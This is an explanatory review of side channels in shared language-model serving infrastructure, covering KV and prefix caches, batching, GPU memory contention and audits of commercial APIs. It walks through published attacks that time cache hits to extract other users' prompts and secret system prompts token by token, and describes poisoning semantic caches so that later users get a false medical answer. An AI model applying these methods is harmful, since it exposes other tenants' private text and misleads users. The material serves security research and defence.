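# Side channels in shared AI inference infrastructure: prompt caches, batching and GPU memory

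## How requests share a model server and how sharing carries information

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that sell access to these models run them on graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. Customers send prompts over the internet and receive answers token by token. One copy of the model, on a single GPU or spread over several, serves many customers at once. Their requests wait in the same queue, run in the same batches, take memory from the same pool and may reuse each other's stored results. Security researchers call these customers tenants and study what one tenant can learn about another from how the shared resources behave.

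Providers run many requests on the same server because computation is expensive. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer and use them again for every later token. The KV cache stores these keys and values so the server doesn't have to recompute them. Ray, Feamster and Jiang (2026) report in *An Internet for the KV Cache* that for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, recomputing the KV cache of about 100,000 tokens takes eight Nvidia B200 GPUs about 15 seconds and costs $0.47. Without the cache, this cost would recur with every tool call by an AI agent that resends its whole history.

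### From arrival to release

The serving engine is the software that schedules requests and runs the model. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the August 2025 code of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, read the code and documentation of ten open engines and found that all of them work in discrete steps and by default admit waiting requests in order of arrival. Commercial providers mostly keep their engines private, so outsiders cannot be sure that those engines behave the same way.

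A request first reaches a gateway, which assigns it to an instance, a copy of the model with its own queue and cache. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes gateways that weigh each instance's load against how much of the prompt's opening is already in its cache. This cache-aware routing saves computation by sending prompts with similar openings to the same instance. As a result, one user's earlier prompt can determine which instance handles another user's request. The instance's engine then splits the text into tokens and puts the request at the end of its queue.

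Requests in the queue share the GPU's time. If a provider reserved capacity for each customer, most of it would sit unused most of the day. A common queue keeps the GPU busy, and the usual scheduler never leaves it idle while requests are waiting. But each request must then wait for those ahead of it, including requests from other customers.

The engine works through the queue in steps. Each step is one forward pass over a batch of requests, and a token budget limits how many tokens the pass may process. The default budget is 768 tokens in DeepSpeed-FastGen and between 2,048 and 16,384 in vLLM, depending on the GPU's memory. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the scheduler first serves the requests that are already producing an answer, then gives the rest of the budget to waiting prompts and splits a prompt that does not fit. If the budget is 2,048 tokens and 48 requests are in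 mid-answer, each needing one token, 2,000 tokens are left. A 3,000-token prompt at the head of the queue gets all of them, and its last 1,000 tokens run in the next step. A ten-token prompt just behind it also has to wait for the next step, although it would have fit on its own.

A model server handles each request in two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. Decode then produces the remaining tokens one per step, passing only the newest token through the model each time. The GPU's arithmetic speed usually limits prefill. Memory speed limits decode, because the GPU must load all of the model's weights to produce a single token. Once loaded, the weights can serve fifty requests in little more time than one, which is the main reason for batching. vLLM mixes prefill and decode in the same step so that each uses the resource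 the other leaves idle, though some engines, such as SGLang, run them in separate steps.

Early servers waited for an entire batch to finish before admitting new requests. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), the Orca system changed this by letting the scheduler revise the batch at every step, a method now known as continuous batching. The other requests in a batch can therefore change every few dozen milliseconds. The engine joins all the requests' tokens into one long sequence, and a mask keeps each request's tokens from attending to those of other requests, so the text of one prompt does not enter another's context. The mask does not stop requests from affecting each other's timing, because every request in the batch gets its next token when the step ends, and a request that needs more computation makes the step longer.

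All of this adds up in the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. *Isonomy* breaks it into parts:

time to first token = gateway time + remainder of the current step + steps that run before the request's turn + steps that process the request

Suppose a short prompt arrives with 100 ms left in the current step, behind one long prompt that fills the whole next step. That next step takes 156 ms for the 8-billion-parameter model that Sun and Xiao ran on an Nvidia L40S GPU. If the short prompt's own step then takes 40 ms, its sender waits 296 ms plus the gateway time, and 256 ms of that wait comes from other people's requests. The sender sees only the total, so learning something from it requires separating the parts, usually by repeating the measurement or by arranging one's own requests so that one part stands out.

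Requests also compete for memory. The KV data of all active requests can reach tens of gigabytes, and older engines wasted much of that space by reserving one unbroken stretch per request. vLLM instead divides the memory into small, equal blocks and assigns them from a common pool as a request grows, much as an operating system assigns pages of memory. When the pool runs out, the engine can interrupt a request, take back its blocks and recompute their contents later, so one customer's long prompts can stall another customer's answer.

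When the model emits its end marker or reaches a length limit, the engine returns the request's blocks to the pool without erasing them. The vLLM design document *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that a freed block goes to the back of a queue, keeps its contents and stays available for reuse until a later request needs the space. Commercial providers describe retention periods from about five minutes to 24 hours. Cached data from a prompt therefore remains on the server after the sender has received the answer.

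### How the cache recognises a repeated opening

A token's keys and values depend on every token before it. The engine can reuse them only if a new prompt matches an old one from the very first token onwards, which is why engineers speak of a prefix cache. The engine needs a quick way to test for such a match, and vLLM uses hashing. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short string that, for practical purposes, no other input produces. vLLM cuts the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a key for each full block from the block's own tokens and the previous block's key:

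k₁ = H(tokens 1–16)
k₂ = H(k₁, tokens 17–32)
k₃ = H(k₂, tokens 33–48)

Because k₃ depends on k₂, and k₂ on k₁, a match on k₃ guarantees that all 48 tokens match. (These keys are labels for looking up blocks and are unrelated to the keys inside the transformer.) The engine looks up the new prompt's keys in order and stops at the first one it does not find.

A support assistant might begin every prompt with a 64-token template and then add the user's question. Two prompts have templates that differ only at token 41, a surname. The first has already run when the second arrives.

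| Block | Tokens | Text compared with the first prompt | Key | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | identical | same | cache hit |
| 2 | 17–32 | identical | same | cache hit |
| 3 | 33–48 | differs at token 41 | different | computed |
| 4 | 49–64 | identical | different, because it includes block 3's key | computed |

The engine reuses 32 tokens and computes the other 32, although 63 of the 64 match. It recomputes tokens 33 to 40, which match, because it stores only full blocks. If the second prompt had contained the same surname as the first, all four blocks would have matched and the engine would have skipped 64 tokens. The amount of work skipped depends on whether the surname was right, so someone who can measure it can test a guess at the surname.

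The key does not identify who sent the text. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, all requests can share cached prefixes by default, and the operator must add a secret value, called a cache salt, to keep groups of requests apart. The difference in response time between a hit and a miss can be easy to detect. For a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured 149.6 ms to first token without the cache and 32.8 ms with it.

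How much a provider gains by letting unrelated customers share a cache depends on how they use the service. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) examined two days' worth of traffic, one trace from each of two services at a large cloud provider. It calculated that a cache of unlimited size would have supplied 62% of the blocks in the trace dominated by chatbots and 54% in the trace of API calls. Almost none of the API users held conversations, and 97% of the hits in that trace came from single-turn requests. Those hits occurred because separate requests began with the same text, though many of the requests may have come from one customer's application sending its standard instructions thousands of times.

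*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) separates reuse within a session from reuse across sessions. RAGBench, a set of questions over retrieved documents, and WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, have similar ceilings on reuse, 71% and 74%. Most of the reuse in RAGBench crosses sessions, while in WildChat it is mainly reuse of a conversation's own history. Giving every session a private cache would therefore remove most of the reuse in RAGBench but little of it in WildChat. Because one account can have many sessions, neither set of figures shows how much reuse a provider would lose by separating its customers.

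### Side channels, covert channels and advantage

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both side channels and covert channels. A *side channel* lets an attacker infer a secret from indirect effects of a computation, such as its execution time or memory use. A *covert channel* lets two cooperating parties use an unintended path to pass information against the system's security policy. The difference is whether the source of the signal cooperates. A customer who sends a confidential prompt and unknowingly leaves it in the cache is the victim of a side channel. Two programs that are forbidden to communicate could use the cache as a covert channel if one sent either of two agreed texts and the other checked which was cached. This would transmit one bit.

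The same physical effect can carry a deliberate message or leak information unintentionally, as Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. They used servers in which tenants had separate GPUs that reached main memory through the same controller. A program on one GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in main memory and timed the reads, which slowed down whenever the other GPU wrote to many separate memory pages. A cooperating program on the other GPU sent it 20 bits per second almost without error by writing in bursts for a 1 and pausing for a 0. The researchers then replaced the cooperating program with a language model that was not deliberately signaling. Its writes slowed the reads for as long as it was generating, and the researchers used that duration to estimate the length of each answer. Their estimates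 had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths.

The colluding sender made the job easier by choosing a strong signal and a regular rhythm. The observer of the language model had no such help, had to find the start and end of each answer in a noisy trace, and failed on about a third of the model processes tried.

The strictest standard for a shared system is noninterference, which requires that nothing one party observes depends on what another party does. Taken literally, no busy server with a common queue can meet it, since everyone waits longer when traffic is heavy. Sun and Xiao apply the standard to one secret at a time. They compare two cases, one in which another account has sent a certain text and one in which it has sent an equally long text that nobody else uses. The provider has hidden the text if other customers' observations have the same probabilities in both cases. These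 observations are the arrival time and content of every token, the usage counts, the bill and any rejected request. Making a cached prompt as slow as an uncached one is therefore not enough, because the time the server saved may still affect how long requests further back in the queue take, which other data stays cached, or how fast the GPU runs after a pause.

Researchers measure how far a system falls short of the standard by the observer's advantage, which is the probability of answering "yes" when the correct answer is yes, minus the probability of answering "yes" when it is no. Suppose an observer tests 100 texts that are in the cache and 100 that are not, and answers "cached" for 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. The advantage is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. An observer who always answers "cached" scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one who flips a coin, and one who is always right scores 1.

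An advantage of 0.70 may be less useful than it sounds, because the false-alarm rate matters more to an attacker with a long list of guesses. If cached and uncached texts are equally common, this observer is right 85% of the time. But if only one candidate in 100 is cached, then among 10,000 candidates the observer correctly flags 90 of the 100 cached ones and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other 9,900, so a "cached" verdict is right about 4% of the time.

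### Three observers

A network eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, sees only encrypted packets. In tests on 28 models, *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that trained classifiers could still pick out conversations on a sensitive topic from the packets' sizes and timing.

Another program on the same GPU is much closer to the computation. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes three ways that separate programs can share a GPU. By default, they take turns using the whole chip. With Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, they run side by side on separate portions of the computing units but still share the memory system and a cache on the chip. Multi-Instance GPU is stricter and divides both the computing units and the memory. Programs share GPUs in these ways on rented machines and on computers with several users.

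This observer does not need to send the model any requests. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a program that distinguished a small language model's prefill from its decode by watching delays in the movement of memory pages, and used the timing to estimate the lengths of the prompt and answer. The experiment assumed that the model handled one request at a time, but a busy commercial service handles many at once. Song and colleagues, observing from a neighbouring GPU, lost the signal on a production set-up built on vLLM because its memory traffic came in short bursts. In any case, an ordinary customer of a model API cannot run code on the provider's GPUs.

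A customer can only send requests and observe what comes back: the text, the time each token arrives, the usage counts and the bill. One account may serve thousands of people through a reseller, or several agents that should not read each other's prompts. The relevant boundary is therefore the trust domain, a set of requests between which information is allowed to pass, and one account can contain many. An observer outside a trust domain can try to get information about it in two ways. The observer can send a probe, a request that opens with a guessed text, and time its first token to see whether the text was cached. The observer can also send listeners, requests that contain none of the guessed text, and measure whether other work on the server makes them faster or slower.

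## Detecting another user's text from the speed of a cached prompt

A probe works because a cache hit saves time by letting the engine skip part of prefill. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the time saved per token on an Nvidia A100 GPU running at full speed. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, and the GPU performs 312 trillion a second, so computing one token takes about 0.045 ms. If the token's keys and values are already stored, the GPU only has to read about half a megabyte from memory, which takes about 0.00035 ms. Reading is more than a hundred times faster, but it saves only about 0.045 ms per token. The saving rises to about 0.45 ms per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, and the total grows with the length of the matching text. Over 2,000 matching tokens, even the smaller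 model saves about 90 ms.

Any engine that reuses prompt openings will show some timing gap. Addagada, whose vLLM measurements appear above, also found one in another engine, llama.cpp, on Apple hardware, where a cached prompt took 9% as long as an uncached one.

In *CachePrune* (2026), an attacker requests a one-token answer to each probe and infers from the delay whether the probe reused stored data. A fixed cut-off time works badly because long prompts take longer than short ones and GPU speed drifts. Song, Pang and colleagues therefore sent each probe with a comparison request, made up of the same known opening followed by a rare token that nobody was likely to have used. They counted a hit if the probe came back sooner than the comparison by more than a set margin.

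The timing test works only if both requests reach an instance with the same cache, the provider lets the two accounts share it (not all do), and the victim's text is still cached. The attacker must also exactly match everything that comes before the guessed text. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this last condition with a 300-token document. A correct guess saved 17.68 ms when the probe had the right instructions before the document, but with the wrong instructions it saved only 0.06 ms, too little to distinguish from noise.

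### Why guessing in pieces is cheap

Suppose the unknown text is 10 tokens long, and a language model can narrow each position down to 50 plausible tokens. An attacker who could only test the whole text would face every combination. One who can test a single token, keep it if it hits and then move on to the next faces a much shorter list:

whole text: 50¹⁰ ≈ 98,000,000,000,000,000 guesses at most
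token by token: 10 × 50 = 500 guesses at most

At a thousand guesses a second, the first list could take three million years and the second takes half a second.

The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on how small a piece of text the cache can match. SGLang, the inference engine targeted by most early attacks, matches single tokens. vLLM matches only full blocks of 16. With 50 candidates for each token, a wholly unknown block would have 50¹⁶ combinations, so the attacker needs to know most of the block in advance, as with a form in which only the diagnosis is missing. When Song, Pang and colleagues required at least four new matching tokens instead of one, their recovery rate fell from 91.5% to 49.0%, and the average number of requests per token rose from 215 to 471.

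### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

Song, Pang and colleagues reported their findings to developers and providers in September 2024. The SGLang team replied that two groups had raised the problem within the same week. Later papers call the researchers' attack Early Bird. Its main target was a chatbot, running on SGLang over a local network, that put a secret system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before every message. The researchers sent the chatbot an ordinary message, which made SGLang store the system prompt. They waited 0.2 seconds, then sent guesses at the prompt's opening straight to the model server. A language model they had fine-tuned on other system prompts generated the guesses.

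With one timing per token, the test detected 88% of hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits, an advantage of 0.78. The often-quoted figure of 99% comes from taking ten timings per token and classifying the token as cached only when more than five indicated a hit. That version mistook 0.3% of misses for hits, an advantage of 0.987. Finding a token took 5.57 guesses on average. Each guess took 20 requests, ten for the guess and ten for the comparison, which gives the reported average of 111 requests per recovered token.

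The attack seldom recovered much of a prompt. The researchers gave up on a token position after 80 attempts, and they recovered an average of 11.6 tokens from the 100 prompts, out of 200, on which the attack did best. Their longest recovery, the first 81 tokens of instructions for a travel planner, took 10,260 requests. They attributed the limited recovery to the model that proposed the guesses, since the timing test was rarely wrong.

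An attacker who already has a long text can much more easily confirm that another user has submitted it. The same researchers built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial API and sent all its users' requests through one developer account, as such applications usually do. One user uploaded documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, and another probed a list of 200 documents once each, counting any response under two seconds as a hit. The test was 89% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 5%. It reveals only that someone has uploaded a document, not anything secret in it, but an attacker may still benefit from knowing that a law firm has just uploaded a particular company's accounts.

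Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Know What You Asked*, did without fine timing altogether. They presented their attack, PromptPeek, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. It relies on the order in which answers come back. SGLang could sort its waiting queue so that the requests with the longest cached opening ran first, a policy known as longest prefix match. Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are". The attacker sends three groups of requests in quick succession:

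1. identical dummy requests, "Imagine you are %", in sufficient number to fill the running batch and hold up the queue;
2. the candidates, which end in "a", "an" and "the";
3. more of the same dummy requests.

By the time the engine sorts the queue, some dummy requests are already running, so the cache contains "Imagine you are %" and every waiting dummy matches four tokens. The candidate ending in "an" also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache. The other candidates match only three and move to the back of the queue. If the answer to "an" arrives between the two groups of dummies and the answers to the other candidates arrive last, the attacker learns that the next token is "an". If the answers to all the candidates arrive last, none of the candidates was right.

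The researchers ran PromptPeek against Llama 2 13B on one A100 and varied how much the attacker knew beforehand. They counted only the candidate requests, so these averages exclude the dummy requests sent in every round.

| Prompts | Requests per token, nothing known | Template known, user's input wanted | Input and answer known, template wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in templates from a prompt marketplace | 212 | 132 | 59 |
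| Role-playing instructions | 126 | 68 | 21 |
| Single instructions | 172 | 50 | 18 |

When the attacker knows nothing about the prompt in advance, the reported success rate is 95%, but this includes partial recoveries. Of the 180 fill-in prompts, the attack recovered 56 completely and 102 in part. In practice, the attack takes few requests when the attacker knows the template, because they can skip the boilerplate and guess only the private details. In one example, an attacker who knew the wording of a fitness template needed 60 requests to recover the user's sex, age, weight and height.

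*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack built entirely around known templates. The attack guesses a form one field at a time, which reduces the number of guesses in the same way as guessing one token at a time. If a form has 100 possible ages, two sexes and 500 diagnoses, there are 100,000 combinations but only 602 values to try, provided that each field completes its own block. The attack could therefore extract 16-token blocks from vLLM, which a token-by-token search cannot do. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports that the attack judged the length of the cached opening correctly 87% of the time, recovered the exact input in 62% of cases in a medical setting, and succeeded in 43% to 100% of cases in a legal setting, depending on the type of question. Song, Pang and colleagues object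 that the attack requires knowing the template in advance and cannot clear the attacker's own requests from the cache.

### Training the guesser

In PromptPeek's tests, more than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten candidate requests. The averages in the table are much higher because a few tokens were very hard to guess. When the attacker had no background knowledge, the token "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom took 4,093 requests. Hard tokens tend to be names, conditions and amounts, which an attacker might want to steal.

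Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OptiLeak*, trained the guessing model to do better on them. They assumed that the attacker knows the victim's field, for instance because the service belongs to a hospital. They first fine-tuned the model on public questions and answers from that field. Then they had it predict every token in the data and picked out those it ranked far down its list. After "Patient presents", for example, "skin" came 478th. A second round of training taught the model to prefer each such token to its own favourite wrong guess. They tested the result with PromptPeek's ordering method on SGLang. For a guessing model of 3 billion parameters, the average number of requests per token was:

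| Test questions | Untrained | Fine-tuned on the field | Also trained on hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (finance) | 240.8 | 20.8 | 19.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 42.0 | 26.4 | 21.6 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 628.5 | 220.9 | 208.7 |

The headline 12.48-fold reduction comes from the finance questions. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of it, and the special treatment of hard tokens adds 5% to 18%. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, because fine-tuning a small model takes little compute and needs no new method. Within a budget of 500 requests, the success rate rose from 2% to 88% on the finance questions, but only from 0% to 11% on PubMedQA. Larger guessing models did no better than the smallest one.

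A model that Wang and colleagues had trained on finance needed 54% more requests than the untrained model on PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset, because it kept generating financial terms. How well such an attack works therefore depends on what the attacker knows about the victim as well as on the server.

### Reuse that is not limited to the opening

All the attacks so far need an exact match from the first token, but some newer software drops this requirement. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and pastes them into the prompt. The same document may then appear after many users' private instructions, where a prefix cache cannot reuse it. LMCache, an add-on for vLLM, can reuse the document's stored keys and values wherever the document appears. Because the keys and values depend on the text before them, the engine has to recompute some of them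 where the stored part joins the new part.

Sun, Liu and colleagues exploited that recomputation in an attack called SpliceLeak. The attacker must know or guess the shared document, and tries to recover the private text in front of it. The attacker first estimates the length of that text. LMCache handles text in chunks of 256 tokens, and in their measurements each full chunk added 38.6 ms to the time to first token and each leftover token added 0.13 ms. A delay of 90.2 ms above the baseline would therefore suggest two chunks and 100 leftover tokens, or 612 tokens in total. They report an accuracy of about 30 tokens either way. But they obtained these figures by varying the length of the document in the request they were timing, so the figures are weaker evidence about the length of someone else's text.

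The attacker then works backwards from the document to recover the private text before it. Each probe consists of filler of the right length, a guess at the last private token, and the document. If the guess is right, the stored keys and values match the new context better, so the engine recomputes less. In a case study with a hidden cancer diagnosis, correct guesses took about 42 ms and wrong ones about 180 ms, and the gap did not shrink over five successive words. In 65 further tests, the attack recovered every ten-token ending, using 63 requests per token.

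The perfect score and the 63 requests are weak evidence about an attack on a stranger, because the researchers gave the attacker 21 candidates for each position and always included the right one. They timed each candidate three times, which makes 63 requests. The test measured how reliably the timing picks out the right token once it is on the list. For free-form text, they expect an attacker to need 100 candidates or more, which would take at least 300 requests per token at three timings each.

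Another of their tests does not isolate the new leak. The victim's prompt was a medical template that the attacker knew except for one condition, followed by a shared document. Guessing the right condition cut the response time from 1,155 ms to 98 ms. But it also made the probe identical to the victim's prompt from the first token, so an ordinary prefix cache would also have sped up the response.

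Reusing cached text in a new position creates a risk beyond timing. A hit in a prefix cache doesn't change the answer, because the stored keys and values are the ones the engine would have computed anyway. *HijackKV* (2026) points out that when the preceding text differs, the stored data still depend partly on the prompt that first produced them. Deviations of 20% or more were enough to change the model's output. An attacker who gets a document cached after text of their own choosing could therefore influence another user's answer.

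### Spoiled probes, lost entries and busy servers

Every probe leaves its own text in the cache, so an attacker who tests "Imagine you are a" and misses will get a hit when testing the same words a moment later. To repeat a measurement, as Early Bird did ten times for each guess, the attacker has to empty the cache in between. Early Bird did this by sending 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each, which pushed out the old entries within about five seconds in all 10,000 trials. These are in addition to the 111 requests per token, and an attacker would need more of them on a server with more memory.

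Emptying the cache also removes the victim's text. This hardly matters for a system prompt, since another message to the chatbot puts it back. But a private message sent only once is gone after the first flush, and the attacker gets a single timing per guess. If four wrong guesses come before the right one, the chance of getting that token right at Early Bird's single-timing error rates is 0.9⁴ × 0.88, or about 58%, and the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.4%. The real odds are somewhat better, because an attacker who notices a mistake can go back and try another branch. Even so, Early Bird's high accuracy on system prompts does not extend to other people's messages.

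PromptPeek sends each candidate only once, so it doesn't need to flush the cache between guesses, but it must recover the victim's prompt before the server evicts it. The attacker cannot see whether the prompt is still in memory, but can retest an old wrong guess. SGLang evicts the entries that have gone unused for longest, so if the wrong guess is gone, the victim's earlier prompt probably is too, and the attacker moves on to another prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues simulated users who each sent about 40 requests every three hours. With up to 200 users, the attack recovered nearly the whole prompt, but with more users the recovered part was much shorter. Two hundred such users together send less than one request per second, which is light traffic for a commercial service. However, providers increasingly move cached data to ordinary memory or disk, where it survives longer. The researchers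 ran everything on a single machine and left open how often an attacker on a public cloud would reach the machine holding the victim's prompt.

Other users' traffic also makes the timing difference harder to detect. Abu Bakar measured this effect in September 2026 on a vLLM server in live use, running a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia GB10. The probes timed a text before and after it entered the cache, and the gap was expressed as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average times divided by the typical spread of the times. With only the server's regular users present, d was 0.78. Adding two programs that sent requests without pause lowered it to 0.21, which was most of the total drop. With four and eight programs it was 0.14 and 0.08, but these further drops were too small to distinguish from chance.

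In another 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied how much of each probe's duration overlapped with the additional requests. The table gives the probability that a random uncached request takes longer than a random cached one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also gives the calculated success rate of an attacker who takes the majority result of nine before-and-after comparisons.

| Overlap with additional requests | Probability that the uncached request is slower | Success with nine comparisons |
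|---|---|---|
| none | 0.650 | 89.5% |
| 18% | 0.586 | 80.9% |
| 39% | 0.564 | 67.8% |
| 61% | 0.531 | 56.2% |

At nearly full overlap, the probability recovered slightly, to 0.574. A likely reason is that intermittent traffic disrupts the measurement more than constant traffic, since one half of a comparison may run at a busy moment and the other at a quiet one. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Fluctuation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted the loss of signal better than the amount of overlap did.

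Even the 89.5% figure overstates what an attacker could usually achieve. It assumes nine fresh comparisons for the same guess, but each probe stores its own text, so an attacker can seldom get nine for a message that was sent only once.

The collapse also occurred when vLLM ran across two machines, where d fell from 3.4 to 0.5. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive because other work was already using the same GPUs. Abu Bakar warns against treating a busy server as protected. An attacker can wait until traffic drops at night. Still, the results mean that accuracy measured on a quiet test machine overstates what the same attack would achieve at midday on a shared service, particularly for short texts, where caching saves little time.

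### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications put a semantic cache in front of the model. It stores whole questions with their answers and returns a stored answer when a new question means roughly the same thing. GPTCache, the best-known open-source version, turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and looks for the closest stored questions. A second model then scores the similarity. If the best score reaches 0.8, the default threshold, the user gets the stored answer without the language model running. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so the attacker has little need for careful timing and doesn't need the victim's exact words. On a hit, the attacker also receives the answer that the model wrote for the earlier user, which may reveal more than the response time does.

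Song, Pang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn that a named person has a particular illness. The victim sent a chatbot differently worded requests to draft an agenda for a meeting about, for example, Alice's heart disease. The victim also sent requests about Alice with a different illness, requests about a different person with heart disease, and unrelated requests. The attacker detected 81.4% of the requests that matched both the person and the illness with one probe, and 95.4% with a set of five differently worded probes. Between rounds, the researchers sent 1,000 unrelated requests to clear their own probes from the cache.

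The reported false-positive rate for the five probes averages 5.6%, but half of the requests used to measure it were unrelated to the probes and almost never caused a false alarm. When the probe had the right name but the wrong illness, which is the distinction an attacker would care about, the rate was 15.2%. If Alice's request concerned one of ten equally likely illnesses and the attacker tested for just one, a positive result would be right about 41% of the time. The test is therefore good at detecting that somebody asked about Alice's health, but much worse at identifying her illness.

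An attacker can also plant a false answer in a semantic cache, which reuses stored answers for similar questions. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, NDSS, February 2026) describes the steps. The attacker picks a question that many people are likely to ask, such as whether a child may take aspirin. The attacker then writes a different request that the embedding model scores as similar but that leads the language model to give a false answer, for instance that a low dose is safe. The cache stores the request and the false answer together. The attacker asks the original question to check that the false answer comes back, and from then on anyone who asks something similar receives it too.

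The attack needs only an ordinary user's access. It succeeded in 88% of attempts on GPTCache's text service, and in 82%, 89% and 87% of attempts on the semantic caches that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, respectively, offer their cloud customers, although the researchers did not know which embedding models these caches use. The attacker has to keep checking for the planted answer and planting it again, because GPTCache keeps only 1,000 entries by default and Alibaba's default setting deletes each entry after ten seconds. On a busy service, the false answer would reach only some of the people who ask, which may still be enough for someone spreading misinformation or advertising a product.

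## Who shares a prompt cache on commercial services

A probe can reveal another customer's text only if both customers share a cache. In 2024 some providers announced prompt caching without saying how widely they shared the cache, and others might have been caching without announcing it. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) worked this out by testing 17 providers through ordinary accounts in September and October 2024.

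### How the audit works

The researchers collected two sets of response times from each service. For the first set, a "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each one token long. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. The response to this second prompt should often be fast if the accounts share a cache. For the second set, an account sent a new random prompt that no cache could contain. Every request asked for a one-token answer, so the response time was the time to first token. The researchers took 250 timings for each set, in random order so that busy periods would affect both sets alike.

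They ran this comparison at four levels and went on to the next level only where they had detected caching:

1. one account repeats an identical prompt;
2. one account sends two prompts with the same opening and different endings;
3. two accounts in the same organization (a company or team with a common bill) do so;
4. two accounts in different organizations do so.

A service that passes level 3 but not level 4 shares its cache within each organization. A service that passes level 4 lets any customer test for any other customer's text.

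If the provider does not cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks this by comparing the fraction of each set that falls below every possible cut-off time and taking the largest difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no caching. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, and an even lower one when they tested a service in several ways, so false alarms are very unlikely.

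A small p-value shows that a difference exists, and more timings would make it smaller without making the leak any worse. But because the number of timings is fixed here, the size of the leak can be worked out too. The largest difference between the two sets is the advantage of an observer who picks the best cut-off and answers "cached" for anything faster. With n timings in each set, an advantage of k/n has the p-value

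p = C(2n, n + k) / C(2n, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With n = 250, a result needs an advantage of about 0.28 to count as significant, so the audit could miss a weaker leak. The last column of the table comes from applying the formula to the published p-values. It flatters the observer slightly, because the best cut-off is known only after seeing the data.

| Service with sharing across organizations | Times the victim sent the prompt | p-value | Advantage from one timing |
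|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 1.00 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 0.77 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.38 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.57 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.30 |
| Microsoft Azure, embedding model | 25 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.43 |
| OpenAI, embedding model | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.41 |

### What the audit found

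Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers and sharing across organizations at seven. The eighth was Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Haiku shared its cache only within an organization. OpenAI's chat model, GPT-4o mini, also shared its cache only within an organization, and both results matched the companies' documentation. OpenAI was among the seven because its embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, shared its cache across organizations.

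The number of times the victim had to send the prompt matters as much as the p-value. On Replicate, Perplexity and Fireworks, the test detected cache sharing after one send. On the OpenAI and Azure embedding services, it detected none after one or five. The researchers suggest that these embedding services spread requests at random over several machines with separate caches, so the victim had to send the prompt many times before the attacker was likely to reach a machine that held it. An attacker would probably have missed a private text sent to these services once, but not instructions that an application sent all day.

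The researchers also considered recovering unknown prompts token by token, but in preliminary tests they could not reliably detect one more cached token. Accuracy fell towards chance as the matching text got shorter. The audit therefore shows that a customer could check whether someone had sent a known long text, which is much less than the laboratory attacks achieved.

A provider may have a cache even when the test result is negative. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens that came from the cache, which confirmed that the researchers were getting hits, but they found no detectable difference in response times.

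The timing also showed that OpenAI's embedding model, if it is a transformer, must be a decoder, which OpenAI had not disclosed. In a decoder, each token attends only to earlier ones, so the stored keys and values for the beginning of a text can be reused when the ending changes. In an encoder, the other main type of embedding model, every token attends to every other token, so changing the ending also changes the keys and values for the beginning. OpenAI's model responded faster when only the opening matched an earlier request, and its output still changed with the ending, so the service was not just returning a stored result.

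Cache hits were also detectable from the output. When the researchers sent the same text repeatedly, most responses took about 75 to 130 ms of server time, but some took about 35 ms. The numbers in the fast responses usually differed from those in the slower ones by 0.00001 to 0.0001 in each coordinate. The researchers suspect that OpenAI stored the cached keys and values at lower numerical precision.

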